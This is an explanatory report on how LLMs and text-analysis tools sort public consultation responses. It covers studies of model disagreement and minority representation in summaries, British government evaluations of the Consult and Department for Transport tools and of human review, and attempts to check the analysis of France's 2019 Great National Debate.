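A report that counted only how often a topic was mentioned would favour people who write at length. Bertaglia and colleagues' pipeline produced 15,368 topic labels from 4,322 submissions, about 3.6 per submission. Because the LLM read attachments paragraph by paragraph, a long position paper could mention the same topic many times. Their public website therefore shows both how often each topic is mentioned and how many submissions mention it.

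### Four LLMs and 1,260 comments

Najera and colleagues tested how much the choice of LLM changes the way comments are classified. They used comments on a 2016 US Department of Agriculture proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept payments from SNAP, the country's main food assistance programme. The rule affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million people. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium whether the writer of each comment supported the rule and what the main argument was, in one or two words. They repeated this with five versions of the prompt.

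All four models were good at telling supporters from opponents, matching human labels on about 93% to 96% of 150 test comments however the researchers worded the prompt. But the number of different themes they produced varied, averaging around 235 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 162 for Llama and 137 for Mistral. When Najera and colleagues took each model's most frequent theme for each comment, all four models gave the same theme for 18 of 1,260 comments (1.4%). For 78.3% of comments, they gave three or four different themes.

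Changing the model affected the themes more than changing the prompt did. Two prompts given to the same model produced lists of themes with an average overlap of 0.13, where 1 means identical lists. For two different models, the overlap was 0.03. A government that changed its supplier could therefore get different themes from the same comments, although part of the difference is only in wording.

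Najera and colleagues then gave the models a list of 17 categories that three nutrition researchers had developed for an earlier study of the same comments. Agreement rose a good deal:

| | Open themes | Expert list |
|---|---|---|
| All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

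Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it, since only the permitted answers had changed and not the comments. One convenience store worker wrote that the shop already stocked more fresh food, served many customers who didn't use SNAP, and would have to throw away perishable items if the rule required a minimum number on display. With no list, one model labelled this "inventory waste" and the others referred to the burden or impact on small businesses. The expert list has categories for perishability, lack of space and costs to business, but the model may choose only one, so the comment's other arguments are not counted.

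The list also ties each argument to a side, with seven categories for supporters and ten for opponents. A supporter's worry about shelf space could be recorded only by counting that person as an opponent.

The argument is persuasive, but the 1.4% figure exaggerates the problem. One comment that the paper presents as an example of deep disagreement received labels such as "reduced access", "food access" and "access concerns", and all four models classified the writer as opposed to the rule. An official would probably learn much the same from any of those labels. A shared list can also legitimately settle a dispute that was only about words. The 29.9% figure is stronger evidence because the models, given the same definitions, still assigned the same category to fewer than a third of the comments.

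The models also varied in how often they agreed with people, matching the human theme on 41% to 70% of the test comments when they used the expert list. Mistral was the most accurate at identifying support and opposition when the models chose their own themes, but the least accurate at assigning themes from the list, so an agency that chose its model by the first test would have chosen the worst one for the second.

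The campaign letters make both headline percentages less certain. Najera and colleagues removed duplicates from their small sample but not from the full set, so a single letter with many copies could change the rate of agreement considerably. They also note that their study covers one technical and repetitive consultation, that companies keep updating their models, and that the 150 test comments reflect one reading. Different settings might also make the same model's results vary more from run to run.

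### An audit based on disagreement

Najera and colleagues propose keeping every model's label instead of choosing the most accurate model or taking a majority vote. An agency would run several models and send the comments they label differently to human reviewers. It would also publish how the comments were spread across themes, along with accuracy in classifying support and opposition.

They tried part of this audit on 40 comments. Each model and one human annotator chose a label independently, then saw other labels and could revise their own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed 22.5% of their labels, Llama and Mistral each changed 42.5%, and the annotator changed 52.5%. Twelve of the annotator's 21 changes moved towards a model's suggestion, and nine introduced a new idea. In one case, a quotation chosen by a model showed the annotator that a label about "less-affluent people" was too narrow.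 In another, the annotator kept "food insecurity" for a letter from rural Wisconsin that the models had mostly filed under access. The test demonstrates that people and models can usefully read comments together, but it had only one annotator and didn't measure which labels were better, so it doesn't prove that the audit improves the final report.

It might not save much reading either. Using the expert list, the models disagreed in some way on 883 of the 1,260 comments. Reviewers could read only the 266 comments, about a fifth of the total, where the models chose three or more different themes or disagreed about support. But they would then miss the 617 comments split between two themes, and any comment that all four models misclassified in the same way.

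The audit also leaves the reviewer to choose the arrangement of themes that best serves the agency's purpose. This helps officials who want to know what a single model would have hidden. Commenters benefit less, because they don't see the competing labels unless the agency publishes them.

### Whose views does a summary leave out?

Officials with little time may read only a summary. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested 18 LLMs on summarizing 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. The topics included health insurance, refugees, tipping and social media influencers. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated summaries on how well they represented those opinions, how informative and neutral they were, and whether policymakers should use them. Zhu and colleagues used these ratings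 to train a smaller model that scores summaries from 0 to 1.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every LLM represented the self-described minority less well than other respondents. The gap reached 0.08 on the question about the Trump administration's tariffs and was about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed people's lives. Because the 0-to-1 score compresses a wider range, a gap of 0.08 equals roughly two-thirds of a point on the human raters' five-point scale.

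Zhu and colleagues then used embeddings to pick out unusual opinions on all ten questions. The average gap was 0.036, or a little under a third of a point, and it was similar for all 18 models. They stress that this is 34 times the gap for randomly chosen groups. But randomly chosen groups should have almost no gap, so the ratio mainly shows that the effect is real, not that it is large.

Some of the gap may also be appropriate. A short summary has to give less space to views that fewer people hold, and an opinion whose embedding is unusual may be off topic. The scoring model is also imperfect. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, although the general-purpose LLMs that Zhu and colleagues tried as judges did much worse. An average score also can't show whether a summary gave a minority one fair sentence or left it out, which is what matters to the people who wanted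 benches.

The evidence on whether the order of comments matters is mixed. Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to order among their findings, but they found no consistent pattern when they tested two models on 500 and 1,000 comments. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found strong effects in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates. Four of their five LLMs, all except GPT-5, represented speakers in the middle of a debate less well than those at the beginning or the end. They estimate from a statistical model that Claude Sonnet 4's faithfulness score fell from about 0.46 for the first speaker to 0.16 for a speaker two-thirds of the way through.

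The two studies measured different things. A parliamentary summary has to report who said what, but a summary of public opinions can represent a late comment by quoting an earlier one that makes the same point. This suggests that order matters most for people whose views nobody else shares.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers made no significant difference to the order effect, but summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries reduced it. This approach did less to reduce other inequalities that Cunningham and colleagues found, including worse representation of people who spoke in languages other than English. Operators can therefore fix part of the problem by changing the procedure.

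### Would people do any better?

Human coders disagree too, and the studies of LLMs don't show that people would agree more. Najera and colleagues had only one annotator, so we don't know how often four people would have chosen the same theme. Four people describing a comment in one or two words of their own would probably seldom match. People also drew up the expert list that hid so many arguments, as part of a study of 303 comments. Replacing the LLM with a team of analysts using the same list would hide the same arguments.

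One advantage of having people code comments together is that they normally notice when they disagree and have to discuss it. A single run of one LLM produces one table, with no sign that another model would have arranged the comments differently. Software does make it easy to test how much a result depends on the settings. Najera and colleagues ran the whole set of comments 60 times, which no government office would ask its staff to do. But someone has to run such tests and publish the results. The British government has compared its tool's labels with those of human coders, but that comparison doesn't show whether the right themes were on the list.

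Defenders of these tools can also reply that a comment nobody reads has no influence. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants to use AI in consultations, accepts that every summary shows some things and hides others. But she points out that governments already collect more comments than they can process, and that residents' ideas vanish into "bureaucratic silence".

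The strength of this reply depends on the number of comments. At two minutes each, one person could read the 1,260 food assistance comments in 42 hours, and the 4,322 European submissions in about four working weeks, or somewhat longer with the attachments. A government that says it can't read these is choosing not to assign enough staff. Fan and Yao started with 786,197 comments to the American environmental agency, which would take one person roughly 15 years to read. In consultations of that size, most comments may get attention only if software sorts them.

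Even then, being counted isn't always better than being ignored. The person who asked for a bench and became one of 60 supporters of "walking and cycling" has influenced the decision, possibly in favour of a cycle lane that leaves no room for the bench. To object, that person would first have to find out which topic the comment was sorted under. Bertaglia and colleagues' website makes this possible by linking each topic to quotations from the submissions, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the original text. But an accurate quotation can still be under the wrong topic, and finding the mistake doesn't give the commenter the power to correct it.

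## Does human review keep the software in check? The British evidence

Officials can often move a misfiled comment to the right topic, which citizens can seldom do. British departments that use AI to sort consultation responses rely on human review as their main safeguard, meaning that a person checks the tool's output. Their published evaluations show what reviewers changed and, in places, what they may have missed.

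### What Consult does and who can change it

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the British government, used the ThemeFinder code to build a tool called Consult. The LLM proposes themes for each question, and officials edit and approve them before the LLM matches responses to the themes. A dashboard shows policy staff how often each theme came up and lets them open the matching responses.

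The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's public record of how Consult works states that civil servants can edit any of the tool's output. Citizens don't interact with the tool, and there is no appeals process because, according to the record, it makes no decisions. The tool doesn't make policy decisions, but it does determine which themes a response goes under, and someone who disagrees can only use whatever complaints procedure the department running the consultation already has.

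Officials read every response in Consult's first live trial, but the government didn't plan for them to keep doing so. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced in May 2025 that major consultations would soon use Consult "without officials manually reviewing every response individually". Officials would still review the themes and could search the results on the dashboard. The government hoped to save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. The public record, published the same day, mentions unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that all responses are properly read and considered.

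The wider launch expected "soon" had not happened by September 2026. The Incubator for AI said on its *Consult* page that month that its team could not take on new consultations, was testing the tool on a small number of live ones, and planned a wider roll-out in 2027. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reported in April that the Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, had already rolled out its own tool.

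### How the F1 score works

Both teams grade their tools mainly by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose reviewers assign 100 labels to a set of comments and the tool assigns 90, of which 72 match. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewers also chose, 72 out of 90, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found, 72 out of 100, or 0.72. The F1 score combines them:

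F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.72) / (0.80 + 0.72) ≈ 0.76

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool can't get a high score by putting every comment under every theme. If it did, and only a tenth of its labels were right, it would have perfect recall but an F1 of 0.18.

The British teams calculate the score for each response and average the results, so a long letter counts no more than a one-line answer. If the tool chooses themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the response scores 0.8.

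The score measures how far the tool and the reviewer agree, not which of them is right, so swapping their answers would not change it. If officials left benches off the list, the tool and the reviewer could both file every request for a bench under "walking and cycling", and the score would be a perfect 1.

### The Scottish trial

The Scottish Government used Consult for a consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew 2,207 responses. According to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), four officials worked on the list of themes with an AI engineer, and six officials then divided the responses between them. Each response had one reviewer, who saw Consult's themes already ticked and could change the ticks.

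The reviewers made no changes to 60% of responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76. Because these officials saw Consult's answers before deciding whether to correct them, the figures don't measure how often they would have chosen the same themes on their own.

Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about the order of the themes than the exact counts, and that the reviewers' corrections had a negligible effect on the order. On average, themes moved by about one place or less, but on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. On the question the evaluation uses as an example, Consult counted 318 responses for the top theme and 277 for the second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. The corrections therefore changed which theme a report would present as the most common.

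The trial also showed that some themes were missing. Reviewers ticked "Other", the option for reasons that weren't on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' ticks were mistakes, and some marked negative comments. But in about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which means an official had found something in a response that Consult had labelled as giving no reason.

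The Consult software had included most of the missing themes in its original long list. The officials shortened that list, and later said they should have trusted the original themes more. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* explains that officials added, split and merged themes, and sometimes kept less common ones that they considered particularly important. Some of their changes removed subjects that respondents had raised, but others preserved detail, such as replacing a single theme about "all protected characteristics" with a separate theme for each characteristic.

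The officials discovered this only because they read every response. If they had relied on Consult's 47 "Other" labels, the list would have seemed to fit almost everyone. This is a good reason to be cautious about the plan to stop reading all the responses, at least until the tool gets better at flagging those that don't fit.

### What "83% agreement" means

The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results. Consult agreed with "one or both" of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, and the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

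Sorting the responses took two hours and cost £240, but these figures don't measure the quality of the sorting. The 22 hours of checking can't have covered everything, because if they are the total working time, they come to about a second and a half per response. The Independent Water Commission describes the check as a comparison on a sample. It handled 4,146 responses from two campaigns separately because they didn't follow its questionnaire. Policy experts individually read the long submissions that regulators, water companies and environmental groups sent in other formats.

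The comparison between 83% and 55% is misleading because Consult had two chances to match somebody and each group of experts had only one. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page gives a fairer figure, which is that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. If 64% and 69% are the results for the two groups, simple arithmetic gives the rest:

| What the two groups did | Share of responses |
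|---|---|
| Both kept Consult's themes | 50% |
| One kept them and the other changed them | 33% |
| Both changed them in the same way | 5% |
| Both changed them in different ways | 12% |

(The first row is 64 + 69 − 83. Subtracting it from the 55% on which the groups agreed gives the third row.)

On this reading, when the two groups agreed, it was nearly always because both had accepted Consult's suggestion. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) describes the 55% as agreement between two teams "doing the same task manually". But reviewers who left Consult's suggestions unchanged must have seen them, so the figure doesn't show how often two teams would agree without them. The same problem affects the F1 scores, which were 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and each group and 0.74 between the groups.

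The water consultation also shows how sorting free text can help citizens. In one question, people had to choose the most important outcome from a list, and 17% chose "Other". The commission's staff used Consult to help analyse their explanations and found that the most common theme was nationalisation, which wasn't on the list.

### The Department for Transport's blind and live tests

The Department for Transport developed its Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The tool runs an LLM several times over the same responses to propose themes. Officials read a random sample of responses and edit the themes. The tool then assigns a theme to a response only if a majority of LLMs agree.

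The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two tests of these assignments. In the blind test, people coded the comments without seeing the tool's output. In the live test, social researchers saw the tool's labels and changed any they disagreed with.

| | Blind test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
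| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 score | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Most of the difference is in precision. People working on their own didn't choose about 29% of the labels the tool had assigned, but when they saw the tool's labels, they removed only about 4%.

Reviewers who defer to the tool would produce this pattern, because leaving a plausible tick in place is easier than deciding that it is wrong. But a person who codes hundreds of comments from scratch will miss some themes, and may recognise them when the tool marks them. In that case, the live result is more accurate, and the blind result understates the tool's accuracy.

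The two tests also differed in other ways:

- They had no questions in common. The live test used a consultation about booking driving tests and a survey of residents of Kharkiv, in Ukraine.
- Paid crowd workers coded eight of the 11 blind questions. The department's own researchers coded the other three, on which the tool scored 0.86, 0.90 and 0.71. The two higher scores are close to the lowest live score, 0.91.
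- People wrote the themes for the blind test. In the live test the tool proposed them and officials edited them, and an LLM may find it easier to apply categories that it helped to write.
- The department upgraded the models while it was running the pilots.

The gap of 0.18 therefore doesn't measure deference. The Department for Transport acknowledges that "anchoring", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, may have affected the live results, but doesn't estimate by how much.

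For a few questions, the department also measured how well people agreed with each other. It used kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a question about transport strategy, the tool agreed less with a researcher who had not seen its labels (0.60) than two researchers agreed with each other (0.77). On the Kharkiv question, where reviewers had seen the tool's labels, it agreed more with them (0.92) than researchers agreed with each other (0.75).

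This looks like deference, but each comparison between people covered only 50 responses. The researchers on the transport question had also developed their categories together, which probably made them agree more often. On the eight questions coded by crowd workers, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other, even though no worker had seen its output. The standard "as good as a person" therefore depends on whether the person is a trained researcher or a crowd worker.

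### Do officials defer to the tool?

The largest evaluation covers a much more contentious subject, the Department for Work and Pensions' 2025 consultation on reforms to disability and health benefits. In it, 125 people reviewed Consult's labels on 87,738 answers. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that individual reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, and that two people reviewing the same answer independently ended up with identical themes 65% of the time. The incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

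The comparison favours Consult, though the conclusion may still be right. Reviewers could see Consult's labels but not each other's. The two percentages also come from different phases of the evaluation, and between those phases policy experts gave further feedback on the themes.

The evaluation also includes strange results for answers collected through a campaign website. When two people reviewed each answer, Consult's F1 scores against them were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored about 0.86. The Incubator for AI found this encouraging but didn't explain the increase. Better themes, different reviewers or more deference to the tool might explain it. The low scores at least show that reviewers don't automatically accept whatever the tool suggests. The score nearly doubled between two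 rounds on the same three questions, so 0.86 can't be a fixed property of the software.

Other details suggest that reviewers were paying attention. In Scotland, the responses that officials reviewed in under five seconds averaged 12 words, and officials hardly changed their labels. Responses that took over a minute averaged 138 words and about one label change each. In the benefits consultation, reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498. They may still have been more willing to add a missing theme than to delete a plausible one, and such deference to the software would be hard to detect from the totals.

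An earlier test gives some idea of how Consult performed without this advantage. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, apparently without help from Consult, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. The advisers matched the senior adviser on 70% to 73% of themes, compared with 62% for Consult, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The advisers also made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping part of a response, while Consult made none. The test used GPT-4o, an old model, so a current model might well do better.

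A department could measure deference directly, and fairly easily, by giving the same comments to two randomly chosen groups of officials and showing the tool's labels to only one group. It could also insert some wrong labels and count how many the officials fail to correct. The Scottish, benefits and transport evaluations did neither, so although they give good reason to suspect some deference, they don't show how much there was.

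### What happens when nobody checks the labels

The Department for Transport requires staff to review the list of themes, but formally checking which responses the tool put under each theme is optional. It argues that exact counts matter little because people choose whether to answer a consultation and those who do don't represent the public. Its guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt". If staff time is limited, it makes sense to spend it on the list, because a theme missing from the list can't be counted later. In the blind test, the tool found only 124 of the 165 themes that people identified.

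The department also defends this choice by giving users a confidence interval for each count. The tool produces the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from responses it has already labelled. They show how much a count might differ if a different but similar set of people had replied, but they don't account for wrong labels. For example, if the tool put every request for a bench under parking, the interval would not reflect the error.

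Reviewing a sample of responses also protects common themes better than rare ones. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each raised by at least 5% of people, staff should read 120 responses to be about 95% sure of seeing every theme, according to the department's calculator. But if only 50 of the 5,000 people raise a concern, there is roughly a 30% chance that none of their responses will be in the sample. The tool also searches separately for rare themes, labelled "golden insights", and could catch such a concern that way. Staff then review the results and may drop a rare theme or remove a main theme they consider unimportant for policy.

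### The reviewer is still an official

Even if reviewers caught every mistake, the tool's labels would only match an official's reading of the responses. Nobody in these evaluations asked the people who wrote the responses whether the labels were right. If officials decide that a subject doesn't matter for policy and take it off the list, a high F1 score means the tool has applied their decision accurately. Reboot Democracy argues that people should be able to contest a government's summary of their views, but neither British tool gives them a way to do that.

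Citizens had no say over the choice of themes in manual analysis either. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends basing the list of themes on a sample of 100 to 200 responses, and the department notes that some very large government consultations never analysed every response. Consult and the transport tool process every response.

It is less convincing as a defence of the plan to stop reading every response. An official who reads a stack of letters can notice that a subject is missing from the list, as the Scottish reviewers did, and this gives citizens a weak influence over the categories. If officials read only a sample, more of that judgement will depend on the tool and its engineers. In Scotland, an engineer was already making the theme changes that officials requested.

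Officials may also read some people's responses more carefully than others'. In the water consultation, experts read the long submissions from companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one. Most members of the public answered through campaigns, and Consult helped to sort many of their answers. There are practical reasons for this, since long technical submissions don't fit a questionnaire and campaign responses repeat each other. Officials probably gave the long submissions more attention before they had software, but the difference will grow if they stop reading the shorter answers.

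In the benefits consultation, the main complaint was about the questions. Benefits and Work's *Green Paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics* reports that the department didn't ask about some of its most important proposals, including a stricter test for the main disability benefit. Of the 47,983 people who replied, only 14,763 answered the official questions, and most of the others used surveys written by three outside organisations. No sorting tool caused this problem, and the department even used Consult to sort answers to one campaign's question about what losing the benefit would mean for people's lives.

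Members of the public seem fairly comfortable with Consult. The Incubator for AI and the innovation charity Nesta held 18 sessions with 144 people, who strongly supported the tool and welcomed its built-in human oversight. The Scottish officials wanted to check fewer responses in future but were uneasy about trusting results that nobody had checked. Public support may also depend on how much checking remains.

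## Could outsiders check the analysis of France's Great National Debate?

The officials who checked the British tools could see which themes the software had given each response. Outsiders could not check the analysis of France's Great National Debate in this way. The French government published the answers people typed into its website in 2019 and a report with the percentage of answers in each category, but not which answers it had counted in each category.

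### What the government asked

Anger over a carbon tax and a new speed limit of 80 km/h on country roads helped set off the Yellow Vest protests in November 2018. In response, President Emmanuel Macron opened the debate on 15 January 2019. People could write in books at more than 16,000 town halls, send letters or emails, go to one of about 10,000 local meetings, or answer questionnaires on a government website until 18 March. Citizens chosen by lot also met in 21 conferences. Université populaire de Toulouse estimates that about 4% of the population took part in some way.

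The questionnaires covered four themes: the ecological transition, taxation and public spending, democracy and citizenship, and the organisation of the state and public services. They had 52 multiple-choice questions and 78 open ones, which people answered in their own words. The open questions drew more than five million answers.

The government used questionnaires against the advice of the National Commission for Public Debate, an independent authority it had asked how to run the debate. In *Mission d'accompagnement et de conseil pour le Grand Débat National*, the commission's chair, Jouanno (2019), accepted that the government could choose its themes, but thought people should be able to raise other subjects. The commission had proposed a website where people could make suggestions on anything and support or comment on other people's. It also advised ministers not to announce in advance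 which decisions they would refuse to reconsider.

The commission wanted the organisers to publish their method before producing the final report and to let citizens find their own words in its conclusions. It said the report's writers should never rank the proposals themselves, though they could show how participants had ranked them. But the official website didn't collect votes on proposals, so it produced no such ranking. In *Petit bilan du Grand Débat National*, the political scientist Courant (2019) complained that this hid the most popular proposals and left the government in control of the debate's outcome.

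### "Human intelligence" or AI?

The polling company OpinionWay analysed the website's data and passed the open questions to Qwam, a text-analysis company. The national library scanned the town-hall books and letters, a contractor transcribed them, and the consultancy Roland Berger analysed the text with two technology firms, Cognito and Bluenove.

In March 2019, Peu, a left-wing member of parliament, asked the prime minister to open both the data and the software's code (*Pour un traitement ouvert des données collectées lors du « Grand débat »*). Peu argued that citizens needed to be able to produce a counter-analysis in practice, not just have the right to one in principle. The government replied in April that the analysis relied on human intelligence assisted by computing tools, not artificial intelligence. It explained that Qwam's algorithm compared vocabulary and staff then picked out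 the most frequent proposals. The same reply described Cognito's "deep learning" software, which built its own dictionary as it processed the handwritten contributions.

OpinionWay described its own work differently. In ESOMAR Foundation's *Big Data Big Debate*, OpinionWay's deputy managing director, Bruno Jeanbart, explains that the company had two and a half weeks to deliver results after the debate closed, and so "decided to use AI technology". The software identified concepts in the answers. Staff decided whether each concept was significant, corrected or renamed some, and ran the software again to reduce the number of unclassified answers.

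So the government was partly right, since people did make many of the important choices. But they worked for contractors and left no public record of what they had changed, so their part of the analysis is as hard to inspect as the software. According to Jeanbart, a panel of specialists in public debate and data analysis did oversee the companies' work.

### The attempt to reproduce the results

On 8 April 2019, the junior minister for digital affairs promised that the government would publish all the data and methods. The minister wrote that some of the software was proprietary, but that the description of its settings should be precise enough for researchers to verify the work. Researchers in Lille tried to do so. *For more transparency in the automatic analysis of public consultations* (Bellet, Denis and colleagues, 2021) found that the official documents didn't explain how the companies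 had chosen the categories or assigned answers to them. The documents also gave no measure of how well human coders agreed.

The official report does show how much the categories left out. One question asked how to represent different political views better. Of 118,356 entries, 42.0% called for proportional representation and 31.5% were blank. Another 20.0%, or about 29% of the entries that weren't blank, were grouped as too rare or impossible to classify. *Méthodologie d'une analyse du Grand Débat National* (Bégel and Vizier, 2021) reports that the official analysis kept a proposal only if it appeared in more than 0.3% of answers. On this question, a proposal that 350 people made could therefore be left out.

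Because they couldn't rerun the official analysis, Bellet and colleagues took its categories as given and assigned the answers again. They described each category by its heading and subheadings, and turned both these descriptions and the answers into lists of numbers. An answer R joined a category C if

distance(R, C) < t

where t is a threshold the researchers set. An answer could join several categories or none. They did this with four ways of turning text into numbers, from weighted word counts to BERT, a language model that was new at the time. For each one, they first chose t so that the share of unclassified answers matched the official figure.

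These are some of the results for the question "Whom do you trust most to represent you in society, and why?":

| Category | Official report | Lowest of the four methods | Highest of the four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local elected representatives | 27.4% | 30.8% | 38.7% |
| Lack of trust | 23.2% | 34.4% | 49.8% |
| Voting and elections | 3.8% | 22.1% | 31.1% |
| Civil society | 1.4% | 4.4% | 31.6% |
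| Mayors and members of parliament | 1.3% | 9.9% | 35.2% |
| Referendums | 1.2% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Unclassified | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

None of the four methods came close to the official figures, and they disagreed with each other. On average across the questions, word counts came closest, but their differences from the official percentages still added up to about three-quarters of the official total. BERT's differences added up to nearly twice the official total.

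This doesn't prove that the official percentages were wrong. Bellet and colleagues' methods put many answers into several categories, so the shares for this question add up to between 171% and 266%. The researchers find such overlaps plausible and think the official report allowed too few. But a program that compares an answer with a heading can easily file any mention of a mayor under three kinds of elected representative. When the researchers checked one method against their own reading of the answers to another question, it had missed 72% of the answers that belonged in the category.

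The hand-coding by Bellet and colleagues is better evidence. One question asked who should provide alternatives to the car. The official report put public bodies at 43.4%, but Bellet and colleagues got 54.5% when they sorted the answers by hand, a difference of some 15,000 answers. They also found about 7,000 people (4.5%) who thought individuals should find their own alternatives, with answers such as "myself" and "it's my problem". The official report had no category for them, although it included smaller categories, some of which didn't answer the question. Bellet and colleagues don't report how well their own coders agreed either, so their 54.5% isn't definitive, but the missing category doesn't depend on a fine judgement about how to classify an answer.

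They don't question the companies' seriousness or impartiality. They want future organisers to describe the techniques, settings and human interventions, compare several methods, and publish the category of every answer so that participants can see how the analysts counted theirs. Ideally, the code would be open too. Participants could also report mistakes, which the analysts could use to retrain the software.

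Publishing the categories would have been the easiest of these to do in 2019. The answers were already public, so listing the categories beside them would have revealed no personal information and none of Qwam's code. It would also have let people trace their contribution into the final report, at least as far as the percentages.

### What other people found in the open data

Bégel and Vizier, two private citizens, published their first results on 31 March 2019, a week before the government did. They removed words such as "the" and "of", reduced the remaining words to their basic forms, and found which words and groups of up to four words appeared most often. Then they read the most frequent ones and summarised them.

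Their word count was crude. It couldn't distinguish between the two meanings of the French phrase *plus confiance*, "more trust" and "no more trust". But the official results confirmed the main opinions they had identified. This is the best evidence that the official report got the broad picture right, and it came from people with no stake in defending the report.

Bégel and Vizier also noticed patterns that a table of percentages doesn't show. About 565 contributions on the needs of deaf people used the same text, and people complained about the 80 km/h limit under questions on unrelated subjects. In the tax questionnaire, 5,185 accounts had replied at least three times, and one had replied 115 times. They kept all the replies, because replies from the same account could differ, and assumed that the official analysis had done the same.

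Another group of volunteers set up a website, Grande Annotation, where anyone could read answers and label them. By March 2020, at least three people had agreed on the label for 277,995 answers, less than 4% of the total.

Nobody could do any of this with the town-hall books, because the government didn't put them online. It told Peu in reply that people had written about their incomes, health and families without agreeing to publication. It was looking into removing personal details, and in the meantime people with a good reason could ask to see the books in the archives. Yellow Vests and academics later studied the books together, and their group, Collectif d'enquête sur les doléances (2022), presented the research as a way to bring the complaints to public attention.

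### The Yellow Vests' rival platform

During the official debate, a Yellow Vest collective ran its own website, the Vrai Débat ("Real Debate"). It had nine themes, including health, justice, Europe and education, and one for anything else. Participants wrote their own proposals, argued about them and voted on them, much as the commission had wanted for the official site. The Vrai Débat received about 25,000 contributions, compared with 569,000 in the official data examined in *Les mots du Grand débat national* (Ploux, Genay and Ploux-Chillès, 2020).

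Ploux and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common on each site. These included "boiler", "insulation", "volunteering" and "incivility" on the official site, and "rent", "bill", "dividend", "disability" and "petition" on the Vrai Débat. They also counted words across the whole official questionnaire instead of question by question, and found "health" 149,178 times although it wasn't one of the four themes. They argue that analysing each question separately would miss such subjects. This criticism is only partly fair to the official report, which found that health was the most common answer to a question about which public services most needed to change. But the report didn't add up what people wrote about health under all the other questions.

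Brugidou, Suignard and colleagues (2020), in *Un discours et un public « Gilets Jaunes »*, compared what people wrote about the environment on the two sites. On the official site, people tended to write "I" and described how they sorted rubbish or heated their homes. On the Vrai Débat, they more often wrote about what "we" should do, and about farming, prices, privatisation and animal suffering. Some also complained about smart meters and nuclear waste, which are sensitive subjects for the researchers' employer, the electricity company EDF.

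The questions explain much of this difference. The official questionnaire asked, for example, which affordable solutions would encourage people to change their behaviour, which is hard to answer with a proposal to nationalise something. The Vrai Débat steered people too, since its environment heading also mentioned agriculture and food. Brugidou and colleagues didn't take the Vrai Débat's votes into account, so they can't show which proposals its participants liked best.

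They also asked whether Yellow Vest supporters had used the official site, which collected postcodes but no political views. On a third website, Entendre la France, a younger public had answered similar questions and said whether they supported the movement. The researchers trained software to predict support from the wording of these answers, then applied it to the official site, where it classified 36% of the texts as coming from supporters. This is a rough estimate, because the software was right only about two-thirds of the time on test data and the two sites attracted different people. A separate study using multiple-choice answers produced an estimate of about 40%. If these estimates are roughly right, the official data contain a lot of the opinions that the Vrai Débat set out to collect.

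### Later analyses with newer software

Researchers now have much better tools than the ones Qwam and the Lille team used in 2019. Guembour, Dominguès and Ploux (2025), in *Semantic Analysis Experiments for French Citizens' Contribution*, split the contributions into sentences and tested which combination of language model and clustering method grouped them best. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) uses small LLMs to rewrite contributions as separate, self-contained arguments. People annotated about 2,300 of these arguments, and software annotated 300,000. The models run on a researcher's own computer, and the paper's aim is for every step to be open to criticism. Rewriting makes rambling answers easier to sort, but it conflicts with the commission's principle that a report should not reword what citizens wrote.

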